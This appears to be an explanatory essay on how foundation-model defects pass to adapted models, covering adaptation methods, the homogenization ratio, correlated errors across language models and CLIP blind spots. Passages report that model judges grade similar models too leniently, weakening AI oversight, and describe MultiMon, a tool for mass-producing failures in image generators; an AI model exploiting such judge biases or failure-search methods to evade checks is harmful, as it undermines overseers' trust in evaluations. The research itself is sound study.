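# How Foundation Models Fail When Adapted to New Tasks, and How Far the Failures Can Be Predicted

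## What foundation models are and how they are adapted

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that a developer trains on broad data, such as much of the public web, and that other people then adapt to particular tasks. A hospital might adapt one to summarise patients' notes, and a law firm might adapt the same one to check contracts. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report from Stanford University, coined the term and gave as examples BERT and GPT-3, which work on text, and CLIP, which links text with images. Bommasani and Liang (2021) later explained in *Reflections on Foundation Models* that they chose the word because builders lay a foundation first and it is of little use until something stands on it. They described the existing foundations as shaky and did not mean the word as praise.

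Many products now rely on a few foundation models, so a flaw in one model can appear in otherwise unrelated products. Products also fail in ways that the shared model does not, because someone trained it further and changed more than they intended. How predictable a failure is depends a good deal on whether it came from the shared model or the further training, and telling which requires some knowledge of how people build these models.

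### Pretraining and post-training

A neural network turns an input into an output using its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. Large models have billions of them. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, sets the weights mostly through self-supervision, in which the training task is made from the raw data and needs no human labels. BERT learned to fill in words hidden from sentences, and GPT-3 learned to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After each batch of predictions, the training algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the errors smaller. Self-supervision also works on data other than text. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes speech models that learn by predicting masked stretches of sound.

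A pretrained network continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers add a stage of post-training. Most companies publish little about either stage, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data, code and intermediate versions for a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more chosen for mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on long documents. Post-training for the reasoning version began with about 2.3 million example answers, followed by pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, and then reinforcement learning. For the larger model, pretraining took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and post-training took about nine days. From the same pretrained model, the team also made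 a version that gives short, direct answers and another that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

"Base" is therefore relative. The hospital's base will probably be a model that has already been post-trained. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced which models were adapted from which among 1.86 million on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. One IBM language model had 146 descendants over five generations, some of them further trained and many only compressed. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads on the site are of models that are at least two rounds of adaptation from the original.

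### The forms of adaptation

The adapted model can be written as f(B, D), where B is the base model, D is the data used to adapt it, and f is the whole adaptation procedure (which weights can change, the training objective and how long training lasts). Two teams with the same B and D can end up with different models because they chose different procedures.

Prompting doesn't change the model's weights. The user writes an instruction, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model processes it like any other text. D can be empty or hold a handful of cases, but this can understate how much data was used. Anyone who tries twenty prompts on labelled cases and picks the best has used those cases as data too, a point that Bommasani and colleagues take from earlier work. They also cite an estimate that one well-made prompt can be worth around 100 training examples.

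In linear probing, the adapter keeps the weights of B frozen and trains one new output layer. B turns each input into a list of numbers, called the input's representation, and the new layer learns how much each number should count towards the answer. Training requires labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the right answer. Because the new layer has few weights, a modest set of examples can be enough, provided the representation already contains the information the task needs.

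Full fine-tuning starts from B's weights and can change all of them. In supervised fine-tuning, D consists of prompts x paired with desired responses y, and training lowers the average of −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x. The number of pairs needed varies enormously. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a case in which 1,000 carefully chosen pairs were enough to make a good assistant, compared with the millions in Olmo 3. Full fine-tuning requires enough memory to update all the weights, and either access to them or a provider willing to run the training.

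Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) exists largely to avoid that last problem. It keeps each weight matrix W fixed and adds a trained correction, so that the adapted matrix is W + s·UV. If W is n by m, then U is n by r and V is r by m, where r is far smaller than either n or m, and s is a fixed scale. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) gives the same formula in different notation. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 8, the adapter trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA uses the same data as full fine-tuning, but *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that the two methods alter different parts of the network's parameter space, and that LoRA often adds strong new directions that resemble nothing in the pretrained matrices.

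In reinforcement learning, D contains prompts and a way of scoring answers instead of wanted responses. The score, or reward r(x, y), may come from human ratings, from a model that imitates human ratings, or from an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. The model generates its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Training can update all the weights or only a low-rank correction, because reinforcement learning determines only the objective. Jiang and colleagues show that supervised fine-tuning is mathematically a special case in which only the demonstrated answer receives a reward. Even a better answer would receive none, so the quality of the demonstrations matters a great deal.

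### Distribution shift

Every method that learns from D relies on later cases resembling D. Distribution shift is the difference between the data used to adapt a model and the data the model is later applied to. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates poverty from satellite images. Its developers pretrain it on images from the whole world, fine-tune it on labelled examples from Nigeria, and then apply it in Malawi, where labels are scarce. A high score on held-out Nigerian images does not show how well the model will work in Malawi.

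Broad pretraining often makes a model more accurate on data that differ from its training data. CLIP and a conventional image classifier, ResNet50, both reached 76% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. CLIP scored 6 percentage points higher than ResNet50 on a freshly collected version of the same test, and 35 points higher on sketches of the same objects. But pretraining does not fix every such difference. A model that has learned to label an animal a cow because there is grass behind it may fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Facts also change after the training data are collected. And CLIP itself did badly on satellite images when used without further training.

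### The claim that defects pass downstream

The Stanford report's best-known warning is about homogenization, its term for the growing habit of building products on the same few models. Any improvement to the base model can benefit every product built on it, but Bommasani and colleagues wrote that its defects are also "inherited by all the adapted models downstream". Much later discussion of shared failures starts from that sentence.

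The claim that all adapted models inherit the foundation model's defects was more a prediction than a finding. The report that made it had evidence that language models carried stereotypes about religion, gender and disability, and it argued soundly that models built on the same component are likely to share its faults. But it did not count how many adapted models kept a given fault, and elsewhere it says only that adapted systems "might" inherit the same biases and that failures "could in principle" occur together across domains. Other parts of the report also fit poorly with the word "all". It describes further training on carefully chosen text that had some success in reducing harmful output, so at least some defects do not survive adaptation intact. It also says that adapted models can inherit good properties, such as resistance to inputs that an attacker has altered to cause errors.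 The claim is therefore a hypothesis about a tendency, and measurements are needed to show how strong that tendency is.

In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, a reply to the report, Steinhardt accepted the point about homogenization but argued that it should be taken further. He argued that known faults such as harmful stereotypes stay unfixed because a shared base model is built from an enormous body of text and images and is hard to change. He estimated that new abilities take between six months and five years to go from first signs to general use, while institutions often need years or decades to respond.

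A shared base needs only one repair when a provider runs the model centrally and can replace it for everyone. This works much less well for models that people have downloaded. If IBM corrected the model at the root of the family that Laufer and colleagues traced, the 146 descendants would stay the same until someone remade each of them from the corrected version. For downloaded models, Steinhardt seems to have the stronger argument.

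### Inherited defects, induced defects and failed transfer

Suppose the hospital and the law firm fine-tune the same base model B. The hospital's data, D₁, are old patient notes with doctors' summaries, and the firm's data, D₂, are contracts with lawyers' comments.

B interprets 03/04 as the fourth of March because American text dominated its pretraining. Few of the notes or contracts in the fine-tuning data depend on an ambiguous date, so neither round of fine-tuning corrects the error. The hospital's tool puts a follow-up appointment in the wrong month, and the firm's tool does the same to a deadline for ending a lease. This is an inherited defect, meaning one that was already in B and survived adaptation. Such defects make the tools of unrelated organisations fail on the same cases.

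The hospital's tool also gives a firm diagnosis for patients whose tests are still pending, where B, given the same notes, would have listed the possibilities. This happens because the doctors who wrote the summaries in D₁ did so after the tests had come back, and nearly always ended with a firm diagnosis. A fault produced by adaptation, like this one, is an induced defect. The law firm's tool does not have this fault, but it has a different induced defect. B could summarise a contract in Spanish, but the firm's model does it badly after long training on English contracts. This kind of loss is known as forgetting, and it counts as induced because B did not show the fault.

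The remaining problem is that a skill may not transfer to the new task. B answers textbook questions about dangerous drug combinations very well, and the hospital counted on that. But the hospital's tool misses the same combinations in real notes, which are full of abbreviations and brand names. B missed them in real notes too, so fine-tuning didn't cause the failure, but it didn't fix it either. Similarly, the firm finds that a model that spots a contradiction between two adjacent sentences misses one between clauses forty pages apart.

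Bommasani and colleagues give an upper bound on an adapted model's loss on its task, which is the sum of two terms. The minimal adaptation loss is the lowest loss that any permitted setting of the adjustable weights could reach. The generalization error arises because the adapter has only a limited sample of the task. More examples shrink only the generalization error. If the hospital used linear probing and B's representation of an abbreviated note does not record which drug it names, a million labelled notes would not help, and the hospital would need another base model or a method that can change more of the weights. The bound assumes that the patients the model is used on resemble those in the training data, so distribution shift can add failures that neither term covers.

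In practice one sorts failures by running B and f(B, D) on the same cases. If both make the same mistake, and B makes it elsewhere too, the defect is inherited. If only the adapted model makes it, the defect is induced. If both fail on the task while B succeeds on an easier or more familiar version of it, the skill did not transfer. This sorting is rough because B's behaviour depends on the prompt. Bommasani and colleagues mention that GPT-3's accuracy at judging film reviews differed between two prompts with almost the same meaning. A fault that looks induced may therefore have been in B all along, but not have appeared with the prompts tried.

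The distinction between inherited defects and those introduced by adaptation is rough, but it helps show where to look for failures in advance. Anyone with access to B can test it for inherited defects before it is adapted. A good test of ambiguous dates is useful to the hospital, the firm and everyone else who builds on B, although each must still check whether its own training removed the fault. Testing B alone will not reveal the false diagnoses, because they come from D₁, which the provider of B may never see. In the experiments in *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the choice of dataset mattered more to whether fine-tuning induced misbehaviour than the choice of model or the type of misbehaviour.

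The training method also matters, even when B and D stay the same. Ettinger and colleagues extended the reinforcement learning of their larger reasoning model from 750 steps to 2,300 on the same data, changing only the length of training. Its score on a test of following precise instructions rose from 47.6 to 68.1, but its score on a test of general chat fell from 74.2 to 69.1. That drop is about four times the typical variation between repeated runs of the chat test.

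Evidence of failed transfer has to come from where the tool is used. B's scores on a pharmacology exam and on tidy notes from another hospital are poor guides to how it will perform on the ward. Someone has to take a sample of the hospital's own notes, have a pharmacist mark the dangerous drug combinations, and count how many the tool misses.

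## How much models built on shared parts fail on the same cases

The hospital and the law firm misread the same dates because both had adapted the same model. Researchers measure such shared failures by running several models on the same cases and counting the cases where all of them fail. But even models that have nothing in common will sometimes fail on the same case, so the count means little without an estimate of how many shared failures to expect from such models. Most of the disagreement in this research is about that expected number.

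### The homogenization ratio

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) supplied the definitions that later work builds on. Suppose k models handle the same cases, and let Fᵢ be 1 on a case where model i fails and 0 otherwise. A failure can be a wrong answer or, where there is no agreed right answer, a rejection. The average E[Fᵢ] is model i's failure rate. The product F₁F₂…Fₖ equals 1 only when every model fails, so its average, called the systemic failure rate, is the share of cases on which all k models fail.

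Inaccurate models fail together more often than accurate ones even if there is no connection between them. The homogenization ratio corrects for this by dividing the systemic failure rate by the rate that independent models with the same failure rates would have:

H = E[F₁F₂…Fₖ] / (E[F₁] · E[F₂] · … · E[Fₖ])

The ratio is 1 if the models all fail on the same case as often as they would if their failures were independent, and 0 if they never all fail on the same case.

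*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, by Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, gives a simple hiring example. Three companies consider the same ten excellent candidates, and each wrongly rejects two. If all three reject the same two people, the systemic failure rate is 0.2. Independent errors would give an expected rate of 0.2³ = 0.008, so H, the ratio of the two, is 25. If each company rejects a different pair, every candidate gets at least one offer and H is 0. Each company's error rate is 20% in both cases, so no company could detect the difference from its own results.

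### What a shared base adds

Suppose three hospitals each fine-tune a model to catch dangerous drug combinations, and one clinical note contains a combination that is hard to spot. Let q be the probability that a model fine-tuned from a given base misses it. Even with the base fixed, q is usually strictly between 0 and 1, because each hospital has its own training examples and training involves random choices.

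Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, compare two arrangements. If all k hospitals start from one base and otherwise fine-tune independently, they all fail with probability qᵏ for that base, which averages to E[qᵏ] over the bases they might have picked. If each hospital has its own independently trained base, they all fail with probability (E[q])ᵏ. Because the curve qᵏ bends upwards, a standard result called Jensen's inequality gives

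E[qᵏ] ≥ (E[q])ᵏ

so a shared base can raise the chance of joint failure and never lowers it.

Suppose half of all possible bases give q = 0.02 on this note and the other half give q = 0.18. Any one hospital's tool then misses the combination with probability 0.10, whether or not the hospitals share a base. With separate bases, all three tools miss it with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. With a shared base, that probability is 0.02³ = 0.000008 if the base has q = 0.02 and 0.18³ = 0.005832 if it has q = 0.18, which averages to 0.00292. Sharing a base therefore makes joint failure nearly three times as likely.

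The gap comes entirely from variation in q among bases. With two hospitals, the added probability of joint failure is exactly the variance of q, which is 0.0064 here. If every base gave q = 0.10, sharing a base would not make joint failure more likely, and a hospital that paid for a different one would get no protection from it. The ratio between the two probabilities grows quickly with the size of the group. Ten hospitals on a shared base would be about 180 times as likely to fail together as ten on separate bases, though both probabilities would be minute. Ratios from groups of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

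### The same ratio without any sharing

Now suppose the three hospitals use unrelated models, but their notes vary in difficulty. Each model fails with probability 0.02 on the easy half of the notes and 0.18 on the hard half, and the models err independently on any particular note. Each model's overall failure rate is again 0.10, all three fail on 0.00292 of the notes, and H is 2.92, the same as with a shared base. The arithmetic is the same whether q varies between bases or between notes, so a ratio above 1 cannot prove that sharing is the cause.

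Testing three models from separate bases on the same notes would help show whether the shared base matters. Their ratio will also be 2.92 if difficulty explains everything, and lower if the shared base matters. Surveys of existing models rarely have such a comparison group because nobody knows exactly what the models have in common, so researchers have to calculate how unrelated models would have behaved.

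Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, call the assumptions behind this calculation a null model, and argue that choosing one is partly a matter of judgement. The simplest null model uses only accuracy. Two unrelated models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ should both be right or both be wrong on a share p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) of the questions, which is 82% if each is 90% accurate. A more detailed null model comes from item response theory, a method for analysing school and psychological tests. It gives each model j an ability θⱼ and each question i two numbers, dᵢ for how easy it is and aᵢ for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The probability of a right answer is then σ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The three unrelated hospital tools agree more often than the accuracy-only null model predicts,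 but no more often than the more detailed one predicts.

A sufficiently detailed description of the questions' difficulty can account for all the excess joint failures in any data. Jo and colleagues prove that for every possible pattern of joint failure, there is some hidden property of the questions that, once known, makes the models' errors look independent. In the example of the shared base, an analyst who saw only the three hospitals' results could classify the notes that this base handles badly as "hard", and would then attribute the base's effect to difficulty.

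For much the same reason, Toups and colleagues chose not to correct for difficulty. A case that is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another, or for a person, so they kept independence as their baseline. Whether that baseline is right depends on how the measure will be used. It is suitable for measuring harm, because a patient whose note every tool gets wrong is no better off for learning that the note was hard. But a hospital deciding whether to pay for a second base model needs to know whether that model would have failed on the same cases, so its measure has to correct for difficulty.

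### Experiments that varied what was shared

In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan used the term algorithmic monoculture to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In 2022 Bommasani and colleagues extended the term to systems that share only some of their parts. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that systems with shared components, such as training data or a foundation model, will produce more systemic failures. Unlike most later researchers, they could vary how much their systems shared.

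The first experiments tested the effect of sharing training data. In one condition, all the models learned from the same n records. In the other, each model learned from its own n records, drawn from the same source. One dataset held 1,000 German loan contracts, and the models predicted whether each loan was good and whether it exceeded a set amount. Another came from the US census, and the models predicted a person's employment, income and health insurance. A systemic failure meant that every prediction about the same person was wrong. Across three datasets and four types of model, shared records generally gave a higher ratio, while failure rates were almost the same in both conditions. There were exceptions, partly because cases that every model gets wrong are few and their number varies a lot between runs. The effect hardly appeared when the team counted by racial group instead of by person,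 so an audit that compares only group averages could miss it.

Cohen and colleagues propose that models can fail on the same cases because they share training data. Suppose one loan applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group that a model can learn to recognise only from examples. The chance that a training set of 1,000 records includes nobody from the group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If three lenders train on the same set and it lacks the group, all three models have the same gap, and retraining on that set will not close it. If each lender has a separate set of 1,000 records, the chance that all three sets lack the group is about 5%.

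Errors from random choices in training are easier to deal with, because a second run on the same data may get the case right. Let q now be the chance that a single run errs on the case, and ρ the chance that a fresh sample of data changes the prediction when the random choices stay fixed. Cohen and colleagues prove that if q is below one half, then with probability at least 1 − √ρ over the sample, k runs on that sample all err on the case with probability at most (2q + √ρ)ᵏ. For q = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and three runs, this bound is 0.027.

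Bommasani and colleagues then tested shared foundation models, with mixed results. For images, they used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and built one model to detect earrings and another to detect necklaces. They built the pair by linear probing on CLIP, by fine-tuning CLIP, or by training the same kind of network from scratch. The models trained from scratch had the highest ratio, although under the hypothesis they should have had the fewest joint failures, since they share no pretrained weights. The team suggested that these models had learned peculiarities of CelebA, and that CLIP's much broader pretraining had kept the others from doing so.

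Among the models that did use CLIP, linear probing produced more homogeneous outcomes than fine-tuning. The same was true on four text-classification tasks with RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. This fits the hypothesis, since all the probes lack whatever the frozen representation leaves out. But the number of unchanged weights is a poor guide to homogenization, since BitFit, a method that leaves 99.92% of the base's weights unchanged, homogenized outcomes about as much as full fine-tuning.

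These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. CLIP and RoBERTa are small by current standards, and the text tasks had no individuals in common, so the ratio there compares only texts associated with men and with women. This experiment also compared a shared base with no pretrained base at all, rather than with several separate bases, as the shared-backbone inequality does. Nobody built the earrings model on one foundation model and the necklace model on another, although most developers choose between sharing a foundation model and using separate ones.

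### Overlap among products from different companies

Surveys of existing products cover more realistic systems, but researchers cannot control what those systems share. Toups and colleagues used HAPI, a collection of predictions that commercial systems from providers including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM made on standard datasets from 2020 to 2022. It covers three services for each of three tasks: recognising emotion in faces, recognising spoken commands and judging the sentiment of text. On all eleven datasets, the three services failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On one set of spoken digits, the services failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the recordings. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, nearly five times the 2.7% expected under independence.

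When errors are rare, the ratio becomes very large even though few cases are affected. On another set of spoken digits, the three services failed on 1.5%, 1.5% and 4.3% of recordings, and all three failed together on about 0.2%, which is some 200 times the prediction. The systemic failure rate is easier to interpret. Across the datasets, it was often about half the failure rate of the best service, so when the best service failed a user, there was roughly an even chance that the other two would fail as well.

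Improvements seldom helped these users. When a service became more accurate from one year to the next, cases on which all three services had failed made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected but only 10% of those it did correct. For example, Amazon's sentiment service became 2.5 percentage points more accurate on one dataset between 2020 and 2021. It corrected 78 cases on which all three services had failed, but it also created 78 new ones.

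Language models show a similar overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. They used models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford. The homogenization ratio instead measures how often models fail together, whether or not their wrong answers match.

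| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 0.423 | 0.60 |
| Agreement if wrong options were picked at random | 0.127 | 0.33 |
| Added agreement if the models come from the same company | 0.066 | 0.022 |
| Added agreement if they have the same base architecture | 0.076 | no data |
| Added agreement if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 0.050 | 0.136 |

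The last three rows come from a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. All the effects are statistically significant, and the features together account for 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, and compared some of the scores with human ratings. The models' errors were again strongly correlated, more so for the more accurate models, but whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference.

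The chance figures in the table are too low to be a fair baseline because models choose some wrong options more often than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and one draws three-quarters of all mistakes while the other two split the rest evenly. Two unrelated models that both get it wrong will agree with probability 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 0.59. If most HELM questions were like that, an agreement of 0.60 would be unsurprising. The differences between pairs are more informative, since every pair answered the same questions.

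Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a different measure, which uses the probability that each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice. The score is (c − c₀)/(1 − c₀), where c is the observed agreement and c₀ is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared only models from different developers within each band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both test collections.

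*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models by now, for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions that had since been settled. The errors of each pair had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82. Spiro concludes that the three act as "a single oracle with noise", but the correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so errors can correlate just because the outcomes are the same for every forecaster. Two unrelated forecasters who knew nothing and always answered close to 0.5 would have errors with a correlation near 1. Spiro contrasts the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from another study. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 0.07 to 0.14 on average, which is better evidence of a common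 bias.

### Lineage, data, difficulty or convergence

Common lineage explains some of this overlap, but most of the excess over chance must have another source. In the Hugging Face regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different architectures gave the same answer to about 40% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 13% for random choice. That is an excess of 27 percentage points between models with no recorded relationship. A common architecture adds less than 8 points, and a common company less than 7.

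Records of a model's lineage may be incomplete, however. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two, but an undisclosed common origin seems far more likely to explain this than tempting wrong options. Developers also train models on the outputs of other companies' models, which can pass on mistakes without leaving any trace in the architecture or the company name.

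Shared training data are just as plausible a cause, but the direct evidence comes from small models and tables of loan and census records. Large language models all learn from much the same public web, and companies rarely publish exactly what they used. Across five topics, Spiro found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' biases and those of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing, but five topics are too few to show much.

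Difficulty probably explains a large part of the overlap. Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with item response theory, treating every answer option as a separate item so that the null model could also account for tempting wrong answers. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. A comparison by Toups and colleagues of skin-diagnosis models with board-certified dermatologists also suggests that difficulty matters. The dermatologists' outcomes were more homogeneous than the models', although doctors share textbooks and training rather than a foundation model. However, the models' outcomes were more homogeneous on darker skin than on lighter skin, and difficulty for humans does not easily explain this because the dermatologists did not show the same pattern.

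Goel and colleagues, by contrast, found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions and concluded that difficulty does not account for their trend. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Goel and colleagues checked whether models were more similar on harder questions, whereas Jo and colleagues used the studied models' own answers to estimate a separate difficulty for each of some 56,000 answer options. A null model that flexible can attribute many shared mistakes to difficulty, including those that stem from the models' common origin.

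Jo and colleagues demonstrate this danger. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, they found almost no excess correlation, because "difficult" then meant difficult for OpenAI's models. When they added other companies' models to the analysis, correlation appeared among the same OpenAI models. They therefore conclude only that the HELM data cannot settle whether the models are independent. The Hugging Face results are clearer. When the null model allowed two kinds of ability instead of one, the models fell into two clusters that matched their developer and model family rather than their relative strength in, say, mathematics or reading. This is good evidence that lineage affects which cases models fail on, beyond what difficulty can explain.

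The remaining explanation is that accurate models converge on the same mistakes even when they come from different developers. This pattern is well supported, since Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found it after accounting for the developer, but it is less clear that convergence is itself a cause. As models improve, they stop failing on easy questions, so more of their remaining mistakes are on questions that invite a particular wrong answer. Errors in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to fail together, because two models that both give the correct answer would be marked as making the same error. If 2% of the key is wrong, this hardly matters for models that miss 40% of the questions, but it could account for a large share of the joint failures of models that miss 5%. Goel and colleagues also found that the trend was stronger among models trained to follow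 instructions, which suggests that similar post-training contributes.

The evidence so far supports a real but moderate effect of shared lineage, on top of a larger overlap in failures that unrelated models would also show. Better data could easily overturn my reading. That would take a large-scale comparison of equally accurate models, built on a known number of separate base models and tested on the same questions.

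### The cost of overlapping errors

Language models that make the same mistakes are less useful for checking each other's work, whatever the cause of the overlap. When Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as an answer key for grading other models, it inflated the scores of weaker models, particularly those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also lowered the scores of models more accurate than itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models. One judge, the largest of three Qwen models, passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model, although the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test. All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to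 themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Correlated errors also make methods that estimate accuracy from disagreement between models less reliable.

Running more copies of one model helps even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents that run on the same model. The effective number of independent forecasters in a group of N with an average error correlation of ρ is about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), so ten such agents are equivalent to roughly 1.4 independent ones. A market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one agent working alone.

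Different models do better, but their failures are still correlated. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than independent programs would have, and a majority vote among five of them improved reliability less than half as much as a vote among five independent programs would have.

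Choosing models for diversity can make their majority vote somewhat more accurate. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 models from 20 providers. They measured how alike two models' writing is by how much better their answers compress together than separately, after removing the effects of length and of which characters appear. Pairs that wrote less alike on 100 open-ended prompts also shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. The baseline for shared errors used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting the wrong answers were, which avoids the main weakness of the random-choice figures above. Groups of five models chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally accurate groups, a reduction of about a tenth that requires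 some testing in advance.

Research on how these shared failures affect people has focused most on hiring. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got no interview. If every firm used the same model, the figure would be 75%, since all the firms would interview the same people. Some of those left out are presumably unsuited to the job, so these figures don't show how many people were rejected unfairly.

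Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, who also worked on that study, had argued in 2024 that monoculture can still benefit applicants on average. A firm with a vacancy keeps making offers until somebody accepts, so about the same number of people find work whether or not firms agree about whom they want. When firms agree, the favoured applicants receive several offers and can take the job they like best, whereas disagreement spreads the offers over more people and leaves each with less choice. Kim and colleagues tested this with 60 applicants and 30 firms that had one job each. Applicants who found work got jobs they preferred more when all the firms used the same model. Monoculture also reduced the advantage of applying widely. When firms ranked applicants at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find work as someone who applied to one, but only about twice as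 likely when all the firms used the same model.

The average covers only those who were hired, and it doesn't show who they are. An applicant whom the shared model scores too low has no second chance at another firm, and the benefit goes to people who would have had offers anyway. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that firms can also lose, because a shared algorithm can look like the best choice to each firm and still leave them all with worse hires than separate, less precise judgements would. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, the best applicants were less likely to find work when every firm used the same randomly chosen model. But firms did best with the latest model from each company, even though those models' errors overlapped more than those of models picked at random, because their greater accuracy made up for the lost diversity.

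*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that firms could share a system that combines many independent estimates of each applicant. In its simulations, firms hired best with this kind of system, almost as well with separate algorithms, and worst with an ordinary shared algorithm. The combined system's advantage depends on the estimates being independent, which is hard to arrange if they all come from adaptations of one foundation model.

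Peng and Garg's argument also depends on a fixed number of jobs, so that rejecting one applicant leaves a job open for another. The hospitals' drug warnings are different, because if all three tools miss a dangerous combination in one patient's notes, no other patient gets a better warning.

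## Which defects pass from a base model to its adaptations

Counts of joint failures show how much a shared base matters, but not which of its faults survive adaptation. Some faults, like the misread dates, survive because nothing in the adaptation data corrects them. Others survive because they are in weights that the adaptation method leaves frozen. A trait can also pass between two adaptations of the same base when one is trained on text the other generated, even if the base never had the trait.

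### Blind spots in a representation

Many systems work only from a base model's representation e(x) of the input x. If e(x₁) = e(x₂), any system g built on the representation gives the same answer for both inputs. When the two inputs need different answers, at least one answer is wrong, and training g cannot fix this. If the two representations are merely close, g can in principle learn to amplify the small difference, but it needs training examples whose correct answers depend on that difference.

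Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, used this logic to search for faults in CLIP's text encoder, which many image generators of the time used to encode prompts. Their program, MultiMon, compared every pair of sentences in a large collection. From the pairs that a second language model rated as different in meaning, it kept the 150 that CLIP encoded most alike. GPT-4 then described the patterns in these pairs and wrote new pairs to fit each pattern. The search produced 14 patterns, including negation, number and the order of events. For example, CLIP gave nearly the same encoding to descriptions of a shelf with a few books and a shelf with many.

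Tong and colleagues then gave each of 100 new pairs to one of four image generators, all versions of Stable Diffusion or Midjourney. Two judges, who did not know where a pair came from, checked the images. At least one image was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs and 20% of pairs from a version of the program that started from random captions. MultiMon ran no image generator during its search, so faults in the base model predicted faults in products built on it.

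A smaller test weakens the case that CLIP is the sole cause. Tong and colleagues took 27 prompts they had used to illustrate failures of CLIP-based systems and tried them on DeepFloyd and DALL-E 3, two generators that use text encoders other than CLIP. About 70% of the prompts failed there too. Again, similar training data or the difficulty of the prompts could explain the overlap.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes 150 pairs of images that CLIP's image encoder represented almost identically, although DINOv2, a model trained on images without text, did not. Models were asked simple questions about each pair, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and scored only if they were right about both images. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, while every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Across nine kinds of visual detail, CLIP's scores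 had a correlation above 0.7 with those of two models built on it, which looked like clear evidence that they had inherited its defects.

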